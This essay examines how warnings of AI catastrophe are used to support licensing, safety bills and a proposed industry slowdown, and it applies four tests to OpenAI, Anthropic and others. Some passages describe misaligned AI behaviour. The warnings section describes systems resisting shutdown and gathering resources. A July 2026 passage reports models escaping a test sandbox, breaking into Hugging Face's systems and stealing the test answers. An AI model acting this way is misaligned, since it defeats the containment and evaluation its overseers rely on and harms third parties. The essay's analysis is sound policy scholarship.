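# The use of AI catastrophe arguments for other policy aims

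## When is an AI catastrophe argument appropriated?

An AI catastrophe argument supports a policy by claiming that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, permanent loss of human control or very large-scale harm. Until 2023 such arguments circulated mainly among a small group of researchers and philosophers. Politicians then took them up, and companies, governments and campaigners have since used them to support licences for AI developers, exemptions from competition law, export controls on computer chips, public subsidies, exceptions to copyright and bans on new data centres. Some of these measures are plainly relevant to the danger, but the connection is less clear for others, and opponents have accused the people behind them of using the warning to pursue their own aims.

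### The warnings

The oldest AI catastrophe argument is about loss of control. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines able to improve their own design would soon surpass human ability. In the modern argument, developers build a system that plans and acts better than people do, but its goals differ from the ones they intended because training shapes goals only indirectly. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and less interference, so the system has a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. By the time people notice, they can no longer stop it.

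The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, claims that a misaligned superintelligence would be "motivated to take actions that disempower and wipe out humanity" (quoted in Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025, *The Stories We Govern By*). MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence or regulate it strictly.

Every step is open to dispute. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They found many bold claims with little support, and definitions of AI that relied on human traits such as consciousness. But they say most of this debate takes place in blogs, books and commentaries, which their sample excludes, so their findings apply less to the strongest versions of the argument.

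Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) defines alignment as the degree to which a system does what we want, and adds that people disagree about what "what we want" means. Alignment is difficult partly because it is hard to describe what we want fully enough to cover every situation. For example, a shop that trains a chatbot to earn high customer ratings may end up with one that promises refunds the shop never agreed to. People can want such problems fixed without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

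Misuse is a different worry because the system does what its user asks. Dan Hendrycks, director of the San Francisco non-profit Center for AI Safety, listed AI-made biological weapons as one route to disaster (Bova 2023, *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*). The other usual example is cyber attack. A model that quickly finds software flaws could help an attacker shut down hospitals or power grids.

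The third warning is of society-wide disruption, which would have no single culprit and perhaps no single event. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes people handing over work, culture and government to machines bit by bit, until institutions no longer depend on people or respond to them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques such gradual scenarios, focusing on their mechanisms. Milder versions of this warning concern systemic risk, meaning harm that spreads through a whole society or economy. The EU's AI Act has its own legal definition of that term, for the most capable general-purpose models.

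Different AI risks call for different policies. A cap on the size of new AI systems addresses loss of control but does little about the misuse of a model that anyone can already download. Checks on who buys dangerous biological material can limit some misuse but do little about loss of control. Neither policy does much to stop a society from slowly handing its decisions to machines.

### The sentence of May 2023

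In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Bristow and colleagues report that more than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers objected that the letter drew attention away from harms AI was already causing.

The Center for AI Safety's statement of 30 May is a single sentence of 22 words. It calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Professors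 from Chinese universities also signed, as did scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, but Meta's leaders did not.

The organisers wrote in a preamble, reproduced in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might help. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement from the time, expresses the hope of moving the subject further into the "overton window", the range of opinions that people can hold in public without seeming eccentric.

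The statement worked by that measure. Bareis and colleagues recount that Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, repeated its warning to the European Parliament in September 2023. They also trace its influence in SB 1047, a California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. The bill would have required safety tests of AI models and made large companies liable for harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

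The sentence contains no policy, and people with incompatible ideas about what to do signed it. In the press release, Hendrycks also asks for "guardrails", new institutions and international cooperation on the scale of the effort against nuclear war, but the release contains nothing about licences, subsidies or who should be allowed to build what. At most, then, the statement supports the view that governments should work seriously on reducing the risk. Each further step towards a particular law needs its own argument, and someone who wants the law for other reasons has a strong incentive to skip it.

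### Four tests

Someone appropriates a catastrophe argument when they use it to promote a policy that it does not support, or that they wanted for other reasons. "Appropriation" is often an accusation, and people tend to apply it only to their opponents. Applying the same four tests to everyone makes the charge easier to check.

The test of relevance is whether the policy would reduce the named risk if the risk were real. A person who expects disaster and a person who finds the idea absurd can agree on the answer, since neither has to settle the probability first. This is useful because, as Bareis and colleagues point out, nobody can verify or falsify the scenarios, only judge how plausible they are.

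*Independence* is whether the policy's backers wanted it before the warning, or would want it anyway. Dates often settle whether they wanted it before. Whether they would want it without the warning is a guess, and the best evidence is usually their interests and how they behave when the warning becomes less popular. Having long wanted a policy does not by itself show that they appropriated the argument, since they may have found a new and better reason for it.

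*Consistency* is whether the people who issue a warning accept the burdens it implies for them. A company that calls its own technology a threat to humanity, and then asks for rules that bind only its competitors, has not accepted those burdens. Developers who carry on building usually reply that stopping would leave the field to less careful rivals. This may be true, but every rival can say the same, so the reply needs checking against what the developer does when caution would put it at a disadvantage.

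The test of proportion is whether a narrower policy would be enough. It matters more for extinction than for other risks because analysts usually measure a risk as the size of the loss times its probability. With eight billion people alive, even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 8,000 lives, and a measure that cut that chance by a tenth would save 800 lives on paper. Almost any policy looks worthwhile by this measure when compared with doing nothing, so the useful comparison is with other policies that would reduce the same risk at lower cost.

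A policy that fails the relevance and proportion tests is unsupported, whoever proposes it. If the people proposing a policy fail the independence and consistency tests, the warning probably had little influence on them, but the policy may still be a good one.

### Three older theories

Social scientists have long studied how public alarm can serve private interests. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes the alliance behind American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because they had no legal competition on Sundays. Regulators were also content with the laws because they were easy to administer.

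The economist Bruce Yandle had come to the idea through his work at the US government's Council on Wage and Price Stability, which he joined in 1976. He expected to teach regulators some economics, but found that many of them already knew it. He was more surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and that some feared he would succeed in getting rid of them.

The bootlegger does not have to deceive the Baptist or even meet him. He needs the Baptist to be sincere, because he cannot credibly ask the legislature to protect his own sales. Evidence that someone profits from a warning is therefore not evidence that nobody believes it. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) reports that economists and lawyers have applied the idea to subjects from antitrust to the North American trade agreement. A former regulator's working paper, *Bootleggers &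 Baptists: The Experience of Another Regulatory Economist* (2018), adds that the pattern persists across administrations, though the moral argument that wins changes with them. The theory's weakness is that it fits almost any rule with both moral and commercial supporters, so it gives little help in working out whose support was decisive.

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), went further and doubted that the public purpose counted for much. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and the state runs it mainly for that industry's benefit. This is usually called regulatory capture, meaning the steering of rules or regulators towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler's article never uses the phrase.

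Stigler's main example is the weight limits that every American state imposed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served a single railway station but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more, which competed with trains. Stigler compared the limits across states and found that they were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where rail journeys were longer (so that trucks threatened the railways less) and where more of the roads had a good surface. Together the three factors account for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel ones. Heavy trucks break up weak roads, so public concern about the damage seems to have shaped the rules along with the railways' interest.

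Stigler's remarks on oil are closer to the AI debate. The United States then restricted oil imports, officially for national defence, at a cost to Americans of $5 billion or more a year. Stigler wrote that this explanation would cause uproarious laughter at the Petroleum Club. A tariff would have protected domestic supply just as well and sent the profits to the treasury, whereas quotas gave them to existing refiners, who did not have to share them with newcomers. The policy passes the relevance test but fails the proportion test.

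Stigler's theory of capture has not held up well as a general law. A critique in ProMarket, an online magazine of the University of Chicago, where Stigler taught, calls his statistics crude and notes that he admitted to having only a "modicum" of evidence. Congress went on to deregulate airlines and trucking, two of his cases, within about a decade. It is safer to treat capture as something that happens to some rules and has to be shown in each case.

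Securitisation theory is more about how claims of threat change political procedure than about who profits from them. Its best-known statement is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the field, quotes their definition, in which a speaker uses "a rhetoric of existential threat" and so takes an issue out of normal politics. The threat need not be military, and Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lists the book's other sectors as the environment, the economy, society and politics. Wæver's earlier chapter, *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), compared saying "security" to making a promise or naming a ship, where saying the words performs the act. An official who says it claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary, and Wæver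 thought it hard to prevent the powerful from doing so for their own purposes.

President Donald Trump's border wall is an example of a policy demand that came before the emergency used to justify it. Congress repeatedly refused to pay for the wall, and in 2019 Trump declared a national emergency to build it anyway. The administration argued that the situation at the border was a genuine security and humanitarian crisis. Democratic leaders called the declaration a "power grab by a disappointed President", as *Manufactured Emergencies* (2021) recounts, and former Republican lawmakers also condemned it. Whatever one thinks of the crisis, it is awkward for the administration that Trump declared the emergency only after Congress had refused to fund the wall.

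A speaker cannot securitise an issue alone, because the audience has to accept the claim, and there may be more than one audience. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the British prime minister, Tony Blair, won the vote in Parliament but did not win over the public. Securitisation theory is useful for showing what an alarm makes possible, but its use here is limited because it deliberately leaves aside whether the threat is real, and so whether the alarm is justified.

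### Motive, truth and policy

Rejecting a claim because of its source is the genetic fallacy; the claim should be judged on the evidence. Bristow and colleagues list several ways talk of extinction benefits AI companies: it makes their products sound powerful, attracts staff and investors, and may bring regulation that suits them. They add that these benefits exist whether or not the concern is valid. Proving that companies benefit therefore doesn't show whether the danger is real.

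Motive does matter when a claim rests on someone's word. If an executive sets out an argument, anyone can examine it, whoever made it. If the executive says only that the danger is great and that insiders know it, a financial interest is a fair reason to discount the claim. The statement of May 2023 relies on its signatories' word, since it contains no argument. But even without the company executives, the signatories include Hinton, Bengio and many other academics. The worry also extends beyond people who sign statements. *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024), a philosophy paper, cites a survey in which 36% of AI researchers agreed that AI could cause a disaster on the scale of nuclear war within a century, though that figure includes weak agreement and such a disaster could fall short of extinction.

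The opposite mistake is to treat a true and sincere warning as proof of the policy that comes with it. The same philosophy paper grants that AI threatens humanity's existence and argues that safety work could still make matters worse. If failure is inevitable, and safety measures let people build more powerful systems before it happens, the failure will be worse when it comes. Few people who work on safety accept that failure is inevitable, and the argument doesn't hold without that premise. Even so, a person can accept the whole warning and reject the policy without contradiction.

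*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) gives a more ordinary example, using a mathematical model. A regulator sets a minimum safety standard, then one company builds a general-purpose AI system and a second adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. The companies have agreed beforehand how to share the revenue. If a weak standard applies only to the second company, the finished product can be less safe than it would be with no standard. This is probably because the first company can do less safety work, knowing the law requires the second to do some. Suitable standards for both companies improve both safety and performance. The model simplifies the market, but a well-meaning legislature could easily make this mistake.

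Wæver saw a similar problem in the 1990s, when environmental campaigners began to call pollution and climate change security threats. The label could bring urgency and money, but it also brought the habits of defence policy, in which the state protects its people against an enemy who means them harm. Pollution involves no such enemy, so the remedy could be unsuitable even if everyone was sincere.

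Careless accusations of appropriation also do harm. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists the breakdown of honest discussion among AI risks, with politicisation as one cause. A warning used for too many purposes can become a sign of party loyalty. Researchers who expect to be accused of bad faith whenever they speak may also stop speaking.

### An invented case

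Suppose a company called Corvane sells software that checks orders for synthetic DNA against a list of dangerous sequences. Corvane warns that AI will soon help amateurs design a pandemic virus, and it backs a bill with two clauses. The screening clause requires every DNA supplier to check its orders. The certificate clause requires suppliers to do this with government-certified software, and only Corvane's product meets the terms of the certificate.

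The bill does well on relevance, because someone with an AI-made design still has to get hold of the DNA, and screening makes that harder. Corvane does badly on independence, because it lobbied for the same bill three years earlier, when its stated worry was laboratory accidents and nobody had mentioned AI. It does better on consistency, because its own small DNA business has always screened at its own expense and has turned paying customers away. On proportion, the screening clause is hard to narrow without losing the benefit, but the certificate clause is far broader than it needs to be, because legislators could set a minimum detection rate and admit any software that reached it.

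A legislator can judge the two clauses separately, since Corvane stands to profit from the certificate but has at least some public-interest motive for backing the screening rule. The sensible course is to pass the screening rule and strike the certificate. Corvane's lobbying record is a good reason to read the certificate clause carefully, but it doesn't justify rejecting a rule meant to keep strangers from ordering smallpox.

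## Did AI companies use extinction warnings to get rules that protect them?

### How a safety rule can favour large companies

A rule that costs every company the same amount burdens the smallest companies most. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety law costs each AI developer $20 million a year in tests, auditors and paperwork. If developers keep a tenth of their revenue as profit, the law would take 40% of the profit of a company with $500 million in annual revenue and 0.4% of the profit of one with $50 billion.

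The larger company may even profit from the rules. If the smaller one gives up and the larger one gains $200 million of its sales, the extra profit is $20 million, which covers the larger company's compliance costs. The profit on any further sales is a net gain. This would explain why the industry representatives Yandle met in Washington feared that he would succeed in abolishing the rules that applied to them.

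In practice, compliance costs are not entirely fixed. A company with more models has more to test, and fines set as a share of revenue grow with the company. But a law requiring tests adds almost no cost for a company that already runs them, while a newcomer has to pay the full cost.

Getting a licence takes time as well as money. An established company can keep selling its existing products while it waits for officials to approve a new one, but a start-up may have nothing else to sell. The officials also need technical advice, and the people best able to give it usually work for the licensed companies.

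The usual remedy is to exempt companies or models below a certain size, but this penalizes companies that grow just past the threshold. If the $20 million law exempts companies with revenue up to $500 million, a company's profit falls from $50 million to about $30 million when it crosses that line, and it needs $700 million in revenue to earn $50 million again. The exemption protects start-ups but not the mid-sized companies that might challenge the leaders.

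### Licences in Washington, lighter rules in Brussels

At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman asked for AI licensing, two weeks before the publication of the extinction statement that he signed. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that someone might use AI "to kill all of us" and to name two or three reforms. Altman proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted independent audits and tests that a model must pass before release, including one for whether it can copy itself and escape. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules. Altman said he loved his current job but would be happy to recommend people.

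Altman did try to limit who would need a licence. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that a new law should not stop small companies, researchers or open-source projects. He thought the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing used to train a model, but he preferred one based on dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were meant for artificial general intelligence, a far more powerful future kind of system, and not for the models then on sale. GeekWire reports that he thought only a few companies could afford to train the leading models, and that there should be "incredible scrutiny on us and our competitors". His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) is milder and suggests that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements".

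The other witnesses did not split by commercial interest. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and critic of the industry, wanted something close to Altman's plan, with a safety review like that for new medicines and an agency able to recall products. Christina Montgomery of IBM, a far older and larger company than OpenAI, saw no need for a new agency and preferred rules for specific uses of AI.

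In Europe, OpenAI had been asking for lighter rules. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on documents TIME obtained from the European Commission. Drafts of the EU's AI Act imposed strict duties, including traceability and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. In a seven-page paper sent to officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was not high-risk in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. It also opposed an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if their output could pass for human work. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out that amendment, along with earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Makers of the most powerful models got a shorter list of duties instead. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same outcome,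 so it is hard to say how much OpenAI's paper contributed.

Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told TIME that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation but refused when anyone offered to make its own safety practices the legal minimum. OpenAI replied that European policymakers had requested its comments, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Its positions in Europe and America were less contradictory than they look, because the EU's high-risk category mostly concerned uses such as hiring and education, while the American licences were for future models. Still, in both places OpenAI favoured the arrangement that put fewer duties on the products it was selling.

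Dario Amodei went further than Altman in July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) described a six-month study in which Anthropic and biosecurity experts tested whether AI could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that are missing from textbooks and Google. Models could supply some of these steps, incompletely and unreliably, and Amodei expected models to be able to supply all of them within two to three years unless developers added safeguards. He thought the danger to humanity as a whole was at least potentially real but too abstract to legislate for directly, so he based his case mainly on misuse.

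Amodei asked Congress to require models to pass safety tests before release, and suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency, oversee the tests. He acknowledged that this could slow AI development substantially, and that the slowdown might be necessary. He wrote of mandating tests for "all models" and offered no exemption for small companies. He also listed the "uncontrolled release" of trained systems among the leaks the government should close. This was unwelcome to developers of open-weight models, who publish a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run or change it.

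In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and co-founder of Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open source. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture. Meta gave its own models away, so it stood to lose from the rules he opposed.

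### What the companies did when a bill arrived

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, was a practical test of the capture theory. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, it would have covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train. It would also have covered modified versions on which someone had spent $10 million or more. According to Michigan Public (2024), developers would have needed a "kill switch" for models that people misused or that went out of control. The bill was much milder than what Altman had proposed. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership*, supported it as the "bare minimum" and noted that it had no licensing regime.

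Most of the leading AI companies opposed California's AI safety bill, though it should have suited them if they wanted a safety law to keep out smaller rivals. Google and Meta sent letters of concern to Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, ThePrint reported, and Meta warned that it would make California unfavourable to AI development. OpenAI (2024) marked its letter "OPPOSE", and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that only a clear federal framework would preserve America's advantage over China. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

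Opposition to SB 1047 went well beyond AI developers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements premature (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024), and House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote in a letter that the bill had substantial problems even after its final amendments.

Anthropic took a middle position, first offering to support the bill if legislators amended it. Legislators then dropped a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. Anthropic had objected to both provisions. On 21 August, the date on OpenAI's letter of opposition, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. It remained worried about the auditing rules and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before harm occurred.

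Two passages in Anthropic's letter support the argument that this was regulatory capture. Anthropic described the burden as feasible "for companies like ours". It also noted that the safety plans in the bill resembled policies that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already adopted, so the law would have cost these three relatively little. But Google and OpenAI had the same cost advantage and did not support the bill, so the advantage did not decide which side a company took.

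Newsom's objection was nearly the opposite of the capture charge. The *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) argues that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, more specialised models may be just as dangerous. Exempting small developers does less harm to competition but leaves some potentially dangerous models unregulated, and every later proposal has had to balance the two concerns.

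OpenAI had meanwhile changed its tone in Washington. Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, praised America's spirit of innovation, and urged legislators to keep doing what had worked and "not make a silly mistake". Fortune (2025) described this testimony as very different from the licensing proposal two years earlier.

California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, but it doesn't make them wait for approval. Companies with annual revenue of $500 million or less are exempt from its main duties, and Anthropic, which supported the law, says it proposed an early version of that exemption. Anthropic's July 2025 transparency plan, as reported by PPC Land, set cutoffs of around $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in spending on research or capital, so it would have covered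 some companies that California exempts from those duties. Complying with a law like this probably costs far less than the $20 million in the example, since most of the work is writing down and publishing what a careful developer already does.

### The power to block a release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find large numbers of serious software flaws. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that the model proved the danger was real and that disclosure laws were no longer enough. Comparing advanced models to airplanes, he proposes that an independent body test them for four risks (cyber attack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three) and that the government be able to block or reverse the release of any model that fails.

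Anthropic's detailed proposal (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 1047, so it covers many more models, but the financial condition exempts small companies. A start-up with no products would still come under the rules once its annual research budget passed $1 billion. On the illustrative figures, the $20 million would be 2% of that budget.

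Covered developers would have to hire an independent evaluator to publish a review of their risk assessments. Anthropic offers a range of options for blocking releases and suggests legislators could start with lighter ones. An agency could fine a developer, forbid further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict the use of a model already on the market. It could act only after one of four listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk, and legislators could also require it to go to court first. Fines would rise with repeated violations and worldwide revenue, which weakens the advantage large companies get from fixed costs.

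President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that created a voluntary review of advanced models before release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a clause in which Trump denied any intention of creating "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. In July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a broad launch.

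Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the White House presented the framework for the review to a handful of leading AI companies in a private briefing in August and does not plan to publish it. Developers may hand over a model for up to 30 days before release. The framework reportedly applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security, though a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that the administration had not clearly defined either condition.

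Smaller and open-source developers worry that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. Others think that leaving open-weight models out of the review helps companies trying to catch up, because they avoid the delay. Which effect is stronger depends on whether buyers treat the review as a mark of quality, and when Nolan wrote in August it was too early to know. The omission is harder to defend on security grounds, because Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish open-weight models not far behind the best American ones, and these models worry Washington most.

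The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single one created it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, also calls the result "de facto licensing". The GPT-5.6 launch is the best evidence for this view, since the company held back the model at the government's request and released it widely after the government agreed. The voluntary framework is weaker evidence taken alone, because a company can in principle decline to take part. The think tank replies that the export controls on Anthropic showed other companies what might happen if they refused. It accepts that those controls may have been legitimate, and mainly objects that the president is exercising such power without a statute, published rules or clear access to the courts.

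None of this is good evidence that AI companies captured the government. The administration restricted Anthropic's models and delayed OpenAI's. Anthropic had proposed public reports, a fixed list of violations and protection against political favouritism, but as far as outsiders can tell, the August framework has no public reports.

### Sacks and Amodei

In August 2026, David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain strict rules that only it could easily meet, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source rivals (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). He had made a similar accusation in October 2025. Sacks said that an AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", after the state departments of motor vehicles where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that models would wait for approval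 while China, with no such constraint, moved ahead.

Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design its proposals to slow the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. He pointed to exemptions for companies below a certain revenue or training budget, and to rules that apply only to the most advanced models. He also accepted part of the criticism, writing that AI does tend to concentrate economic power because training and running the best models takes so much computing.

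The exemptions are a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, since the $500 million company in the example would pay nothing under Anthropic's 2026 proposal. They are a weaker answer for open-weight developers. A regulator can order a company to restrict access to a model that runs on the company's own computers, but nobody can recall parameters that thousands of people have downloaded. A large developer that publishes its models would therefore be unable to carry out one of Anthropic's suggested remedies, and start-ups that build on those models could suffer even though they are exempt. Amodei said he wanted rules that leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks. That is a fair aim, but the details still have to be settled.

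Sacks's point about queues applies more to Amodei's comparison with airplanes than to Anthropic's proposal. The agency Anthropic proposed would step in after a violation and would not have to approve every model in turn. The existing arrangement most like a queue is the 30-day review run by the administration in which Sacks had served.

Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, sided with Amodei and noted that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite plenty of regulation. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but a restaurant inspection is cheap, and few companies could afford to train a leading model even without any rules. Kahn also reports that Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of $65 billion a year. A $20 million cost would be about 0.03% of that, so Sacks is right that Anthropic could easily afford to comply.

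### The four tests, company by company

Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement and the company opposed SB 1047, so it had no extinction warning to use in seeking protective rules. Google's case is slightly less clear-cut, because Hassabis signed as head of its AI division and Google later raised concerns about the California bill. But signing the statement did not commit Google to a particular policy, and its record on these bills does not include a request for a rule that would have protected it.

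OpenAI's proposals do well on relevance. Testing whether a model can copy itself or help someone create a new pathogen directly addresses loss of control and misuse, and a company that could lose its licence would take the tests seriously. The proposals are mixed on proportion. Licensing is one of the most restrictive tools a government has, but Altman also mentioned registration, which is much less restrictive, and he wanted to exempt small developers.

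OpenAI does worst on consistency. It resisted duties on its own products in Europe, then opposed a Californian bill much weaker than the licences Altman had requested. It argues that such rules should be federal. That is reasonable for a company that would otherwise face many different state laws, but it does not explain why Altman's message to Congress in 2025 was so different from his earlier request for licences.

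The same change of tone makes it hard to believe that OpenAI wanted licences mainly to keep out competitors, since it had at least as many competitors in 2025 as in 2023. More likely, it asked for regulation because doing so carried little risk when Congress seemed unlikely to pass any, and because it made the company look responsible. If so, OpenAI gained goodwill from the warning but never got the protective rule.

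The rules Anthropic supports are relevant to the risks it names, but they have the gap that Newsom saw in SB 1047, because a company with modest revenue could build a dangerous model and remain exempt. Critics underrate the evidence that Anthropic did not first want the rules for some other purpose. Amodei asked for mandatory testing in 2023, when Anthropic was a tiny fraction of its present size, and there is no sign that the company had wanted the same rules earlier. It does have an interest in them now, because it markets itself as the careful developer and already does much of what the rules would require.

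Anthropic's consistency is harder to judge. In 2023 Amodei asked for tests that models must pass before release. In 2024, when a legislature was ready to act, Anthropic objected to state enforcement before harm had occurred. In 2026 it again asked for a power to block releases. Anthropic says the science of testing was too young for strict rules in 2024. It did not invent this explanation afterwards, because its letter to Newsom said that a more prescriptive law might make sense in as little as two to three years, and the 2026 proposal came 22 months later. But the science was even younger in 2023, as Amodei told the Senate then, and he asked for strict rules anyway.

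Anthropic has accepted more of the regulatory burden than OpenAI. It came to favor SB 1047, which its main competitors opposed, and the rules it proposed in 2026 would apply to its own models. It also continues to build the technology it warns about. In 2023 Amodei defended this by arguing that the benefits will be great, that adversaries would take the lead if America stopped, and that safety research requires powerful models. The 2026 debate over a joint slowdown, for which companies might need an antitrust exemption, is relevant to how much Anthropic would slow down if its competitors agreed to do the same.

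Anthropic's limits on the agency are narrow enough to be proportionate, but the arrangement for who pays may not be. Anthropic suggests paying the evaluators with government money or a pooled industry fund, mainly to keep them independent of the companies they examine. Legislators could remove most of the advantage that a fixed cost gives large companies by collecting the industry fund as a share of revenue. At a rate of 0.04%, the $50 billion company in the example would still pay $20 million, and the $500 million company would pay $200,000.

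## Was the 2026 call for a joint slowdown about safety or competition?

By the summer of 2026, companies racing to build more powerful AI were asking for help to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that on 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. A flaw in one model's goals could then pass into the models it designs before anyone found it.

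Competition law treats most agreements between competitors to produce less as illegal, so some of the companies wanted an antitrust exemption that would let them agree to slow down together. Critics thought this would lead to a cartel.

### From the July letter to the September essay

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took the answers to the security test that OpenAI was giving them. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training.

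A week later more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

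Like the 2023 extinction statement, the letter drew people who wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for a coordinated slowdown. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording, so it was not purely a staff initiative.

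Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8–9 September, and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the company, responded. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He had signed a letter on the same theme more than six weeks earlier, so the essay may not have been a response to trouble among his staff.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes the essay's three-part plan. First, every leading developer would admit outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, and give them employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. Second, all AI companies in democratic countries would commit to common rules. Third, there would be coordination with China on developing models. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators at once, without waiting for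 its rivals.

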